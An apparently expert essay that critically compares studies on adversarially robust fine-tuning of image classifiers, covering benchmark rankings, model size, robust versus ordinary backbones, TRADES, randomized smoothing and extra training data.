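Robust backbones do much better when fine-tuning can change the model less. They hold the top four places after five epochs of full fine-tuning and the top eight after linear probing. This fits the earlier results on CIFAR, where five epochs were enough to adapt existing robustness.

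However, none of these classifiers performs well. The highest average accuracy is 25.8% after 5 epochs and 30.4% after linear probing, both less than half of the 66.0% that 50 epochs of full fine-tuning can reach.

The Borda score also behaves oddly when most classifiers fail. EfficientNet-B0, a small convolutional network with ordinary pre-training, takes tenth place in linear probing with an average accuracy of 1.8%. A classifier that gives every image the same label would score

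$$\frac{1}{6}\left(\frac{1}{102}+\frac{1}{21}+\frac{1}{196}+\frac{1}{37}+\frac{1}{100}+\frac{1}{101}\right) \approx 1.8\%$$

on these datasets, since the denominators are their numbers of classes. EfficientNet-B0 had probably learned nothing. But no attack can lower the accuracy of a constant classifier, so it beats every useful classifier that an attack reduces to zero. An ordinary ConvNeXt-B with 26.4% average accuracy finished three places lower.

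The robust DeiT-S still has the highest average accuracy in linear probing, but the next three backbones are ordinary ones, with 26 to 27%. Their scores presumably come from clean and corrupted images, because frozen ordinary backbones did badly under attack in other studies.

The benchmark recommends linear probing with TRADES as a quick way to predict which configurations will do well after 50 epochs of full fine-tuning. It did predict them better than the 5-epoch runs did, but adversarial linear probing with a multi-step attack takes nearly as long as full fine-tuning.

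### Does robust pre-training gain less from size?

Large networks (80–90 million parameters) did better than medium ones (25–30 million). *A Guide to Robust Generalization* measures the gain as the difference between the two average Borda scores divided by their mean:

| Pre-training | Gain from medium to large |
|---|---|
| Adversarial supervised | 12% |
| Supervised, one dataset | 43% |
| Supervised, two datasets in turn | 44% |
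| Self-supervised, images only | 80% |

It concludes that adversarially pre-training larger networks may have limited returns, and suggests that robust medium-sized networks already do so well that there is less left to gain.

The evidence for this is limited. Only two of the robust backbones are large, and the 12% may mostly reflect the poor performance of one of them, ViT-B. Within the ConvNeXt family the pattern reverses, with the same formula giving a gain of about 32% for robust backbones and 13% for ordinary ones trained on ImageNet-1k.

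The 80% gain is inflated for a different reason. The ranking tables list the DINO backbone as medium, although it is a ViT-B and the benchmark's own list of backbones classes it as large. Because it scored very poorly, this misclassification lowers the medium average and raises the large one. Moving it to the large group reduces the gain to about 43%, the same as for supervised pre-training.

The benchmark includes only four image-only self-supervised backbones: MAE, DINO and two sizes of EVA02. They ranked from 6th to 79th with TRADES, so an average over them means little. None had adversarial pre-training, so the benchmark doesn't test methods such as ACL or MIMIR.

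Tuning probably also favoured small networks, because every configuration got 140 minutes of hyperparameter search on one GPU, which allows fewer trials for a large network than for a small one. The large networks still performed better. The time limit may matter more for close comparisons between large networks, where one lucky trial could decide the ranking.

The benchmark's recommendations also include fine-tuning a robust backbone with a different loss from the one used in pre-training, as the best robust configuration did on five of the six datasets. But all the robust backbones had been pre-trained with plain adversarial training, so the different loss was always TRADES, which did better overall anyway.

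### Is a robust backbone necessary?

Hua and colleagues argue that it is. Their strongest evidence comes from methods that freeze most of the backbone, and the benchmark's linear-probing results support the same conclusion. The dispute is about full fine-tuning, where Hua and colleagues' results vary a lot by dataset. The table gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under PGD-10 at 8/255, both in per cent.

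| Backbone and pre-training | CIFAR-10 | Caltech256 |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, ordinary | 87.9 / 50.5 | 52.8 / 25.9 |
| ViT-B, CLIP | 78.5 / 45.3 | 37.2 / 5.3 |
| ViT-B, adversarial | 89.3 / 51.6 | 71.0 / 36.7 |
| Swin-B, ordinary | 87.5 / 51.8 | 62.7 / 34.8 |
| Swin-B, adversarial | 93.0 / 59.1 | 77.4 / 49.1 |

For ViT-B on CIFAR-10, robust initialisation raises accuracy by about one point. On Caltech256, with 57 training images per class, it raises accuracy by 11 points under attack and 18 points on clean images. Calling robust initialisation "necessary" is too strong for CIFAR-10 but reasonable for Caltech256, at least with this training recipe.

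Ngnawé and colleagues tested Epsilon-Scheduling on both robust and ordinary backbones, which lets us check whether a better schedule removes the need for a robust backbone. The results below are for ConvNeXt-B at 4/255, with clean accuracy followed by accuracy under ten-step APGD.

| Start and budget | Aircraft | Caltech256 | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, fixed | 7.6 / 4.5 | 83.3 / 61.5 | 69.6 / 43.2 |
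| Ordinary, scheduled | 78.4 / 38.0 | 89.4 / 61.5 | 88.9 / 57.7 |
| CLIP, scheduled | 81.7 / 50.7 | 81.2 / 52.7 | 90.9 / 74.1 |
| Adversarial, fixed | 78.3 / 62.0 | 85.2 / 67.1 | 86.1 / 68.4 |

With the schedule, the ordinary supervised backbone matches or beats the robust one on clean images but stays 6 to 24 points behind under attack. The CLIP backbone beats the robust one on both measures on Cars but does worse under attack on the other two datasets. So a robust backbone isn't strictly necessary, but on this evidence it is usually the better choice when accuracy at the full budget matters most.

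### Why the studies disagree

The benchmark and the scheduling study share six authors, and the benchmark includes all six of the ordinary backbones used in the scheduling study, so it is odd that ordinary backbones perform best in one study and very poorly in the other.

Some of the conflict may come from averaging. A classifier could fail completely on Aircraft and Cars and still get a respectable average over six datasets. The CLIP ConvNeXt-B gives a rough test of this. In the scheduling study, with plain adversarial training at a fixed 4/255, it reached only 3.1% clean accuracy on Aircraft and 2.8% on Cars. Suppose it did no better on these two datasets in the benchmark. To reach its overall average there, it would have needed the following accuracy on the other four, averaged over clean images, corruptions and all three attacks:

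- 76% with plain adversarial training, which is high but perhaps possible;
- 96% with TRADES, which is not believable for datasets this small under AutoAttack.

It must therefore have learned at least one of the two difficult datasets with TRADES. It may have failed on both with plain adversarial training, as it did in the scheduling study.

That makes the loss a likely cause. TRADES has a term for unattacked images, so the network can start learning to tell aircraft apart even while the attack is at full strength. Plain adversarial training uses only attacked images, and an ordinary backbone's features are useless on those at first. TRADES might therefore serve some of the same purpose as the schedule. This is a guess, and it can't be the full explanation, because the ordinary DeiT-S did worse with TRADES than without it.

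The studies differ in several other ways that could matter:

| | *A Guide to Robust Generalization* | Hua and colleagues | Ngnawé and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training budget | 4/255 | 8/255 | 4/255 and 8/255 |
| Loss | Plain and TRADES | Plain | Plain |
| Attack steps in training | 10 | 7 | 7 |
| Learning rate | Separate for backbone and final layer | One | Apparently one |
| Tuning | 140 minutes, judged by training objective on validation images | Grid search, judged by validation performance | 30 minutes, judged by clean accuracy |
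| Epochs of full fine-tuning | 5 or 50 | 20 to 60, with early stopping | 50 |
| Budget during training | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed or scheduled |

After the loss, separate learning rates seem the most plausible explanation, because a new final layer has a lot to learn while a pre-trained backbone can easily change too much. The larger budget used by Hua and colleagues would also put ordinary backbones at a disadvantage, since larger budgets delay learning for longer. The gap between 30 and 140 minutes of tuning is smaller than it looks, because the benchmark's search ran on much older GPUs.

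One experiment could separate most of these explanations. It would use a single architecture, such as ConvNeXt-B, with ordinary and adversarial weights trained on the same ImageNet-1k images. It would test both starts under every combination of plain training or TRADES, a fixed or scheduled budget, and one or two learning rates. That makes 16 combinations per dataset, each with the same number of tuning trials and several random seeds. Aircraft, Cars and Caltech256 would cover the range from frequent failure to fairly easy transfer, and the experiment would have to report clean accuracy and AutoAttack accuracy separately.

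If the robust starting point still led under AutoAttack when each starting point was trained with its best recipe, Hua and colleagues' claim would hold for full fine-tuning too. If the lead vanished with TRADES or separate learning rates, the failures of ordinary backbones would be mostly due to the training recipe. The scheduling results make the first outcome look somewhat more likely to me than the benchmark's ranking would suggest, but they cover only plain adversarial training.

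### Pre-training on extra data, or training on it directly

A developer with extra images can use them for pre-training or add them to the adversarial training data. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, tried both on CIFAR-10. They measured certified robustness, a mathematical guarantee that no perturbation up to a given size can change the prediction. AutoAttack can only show that its attacks failed to find a perturbation that changes the prediction.

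Their guarantee comes from randomized smoothing. The smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to an image many times, classifies each noisy copy with an ordinary network, and returns the most common answer. If the network gives the top class with probability $p_A$ and the runner-up with probability $p_B$, no perturbation with an $\ell_2$ norm below

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

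can change the answer, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, the radius $R$ is 0.64. In practice the two probabilities are estimates from samples, so the guarantee holds with high probability and not with certainty.

Salman and colleagues improved the underlying network by training it on adversarial attacks against the smoothed classifier. The attack averages the network's predicted probabilities over up to eight noisy copies of the image and follows the gradient of the loss on that average, so each attack step takes up to eight times the usual computation. The table gives certified accuracy, the percentage of test images that the classifier labels correctly with a guarantee at the stated radius. Each figure comes from the best classifier at that radius.

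| Training | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier smoothing method | 61 | 43 | 22 | 13 | 7 |
| Adversarial training of the smoothed classifier | 73 | 58 | 38 | 29 | 18 |
| With pre-training | 80 | 62 | 38 | 30 | 19 |
| With semi-supervised learning | 80 | 63 | 40 | 29 | 19 |
| With both | 81 | 63 | 37 | 29 | 18 |

At a radius of 0.25, pre-training and semi-supervised learning (which also trains on unlabelled images) each add 7 points, and the two together add 8, so their benefits seem to largely overlap. Neither helps much at radii of 1.0 and above, where adversarial training accounts for nearly all of the improvement.

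Adding extra data directly to training seems to improve ordinary robust accuracy more than pre-training does. On CIFAR-10, Rice and colleagues' 500,000 extra images with guessed labels raised robust accuracy by 6.5 points under PGD, while adversarial pre-training on ImageNet raised it by only 2 or 3 points under AutoAttack. The comparison is loose because the networks and attacks differ.

Self-training, which means adversarial training on guessed labels as well as true ones, produced the larger gain. It needs extra images that show the right classes, and the guessed labels must be mostly correct. Half a million photographs of everyday objects would be of little use for self-training a classifier of aircraft variants, but they could still be used to pre-train it. Self-training also makes each adversarial epoch on CIFAR-10 eleven times as long, and that computation doesn't benefit the next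 task.

The two approaches can still help each other when labels are scarce. In one such case, adversarial contrastive pre-training made the guessed labels much more accurate. Salman and colleagues' classifiers had far more labels to learn from, which may be why combining the two approaches helped so little.

Where suitable unlabelled images don't exist, a generative model can produce some. One option is a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image in many small steps. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) links the benefit of generated images to the quality of the generator, and *A Guide to Robust Generalization* cites it as an example of the leading benchmark results associated with TRADES. Xu and colleagues combined 5 million generated images with masked pre-training on CIFAR-10, but their comparisons varied the starting weights and not the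 images, so they don't show how much the generated images contributed to the final robustness.
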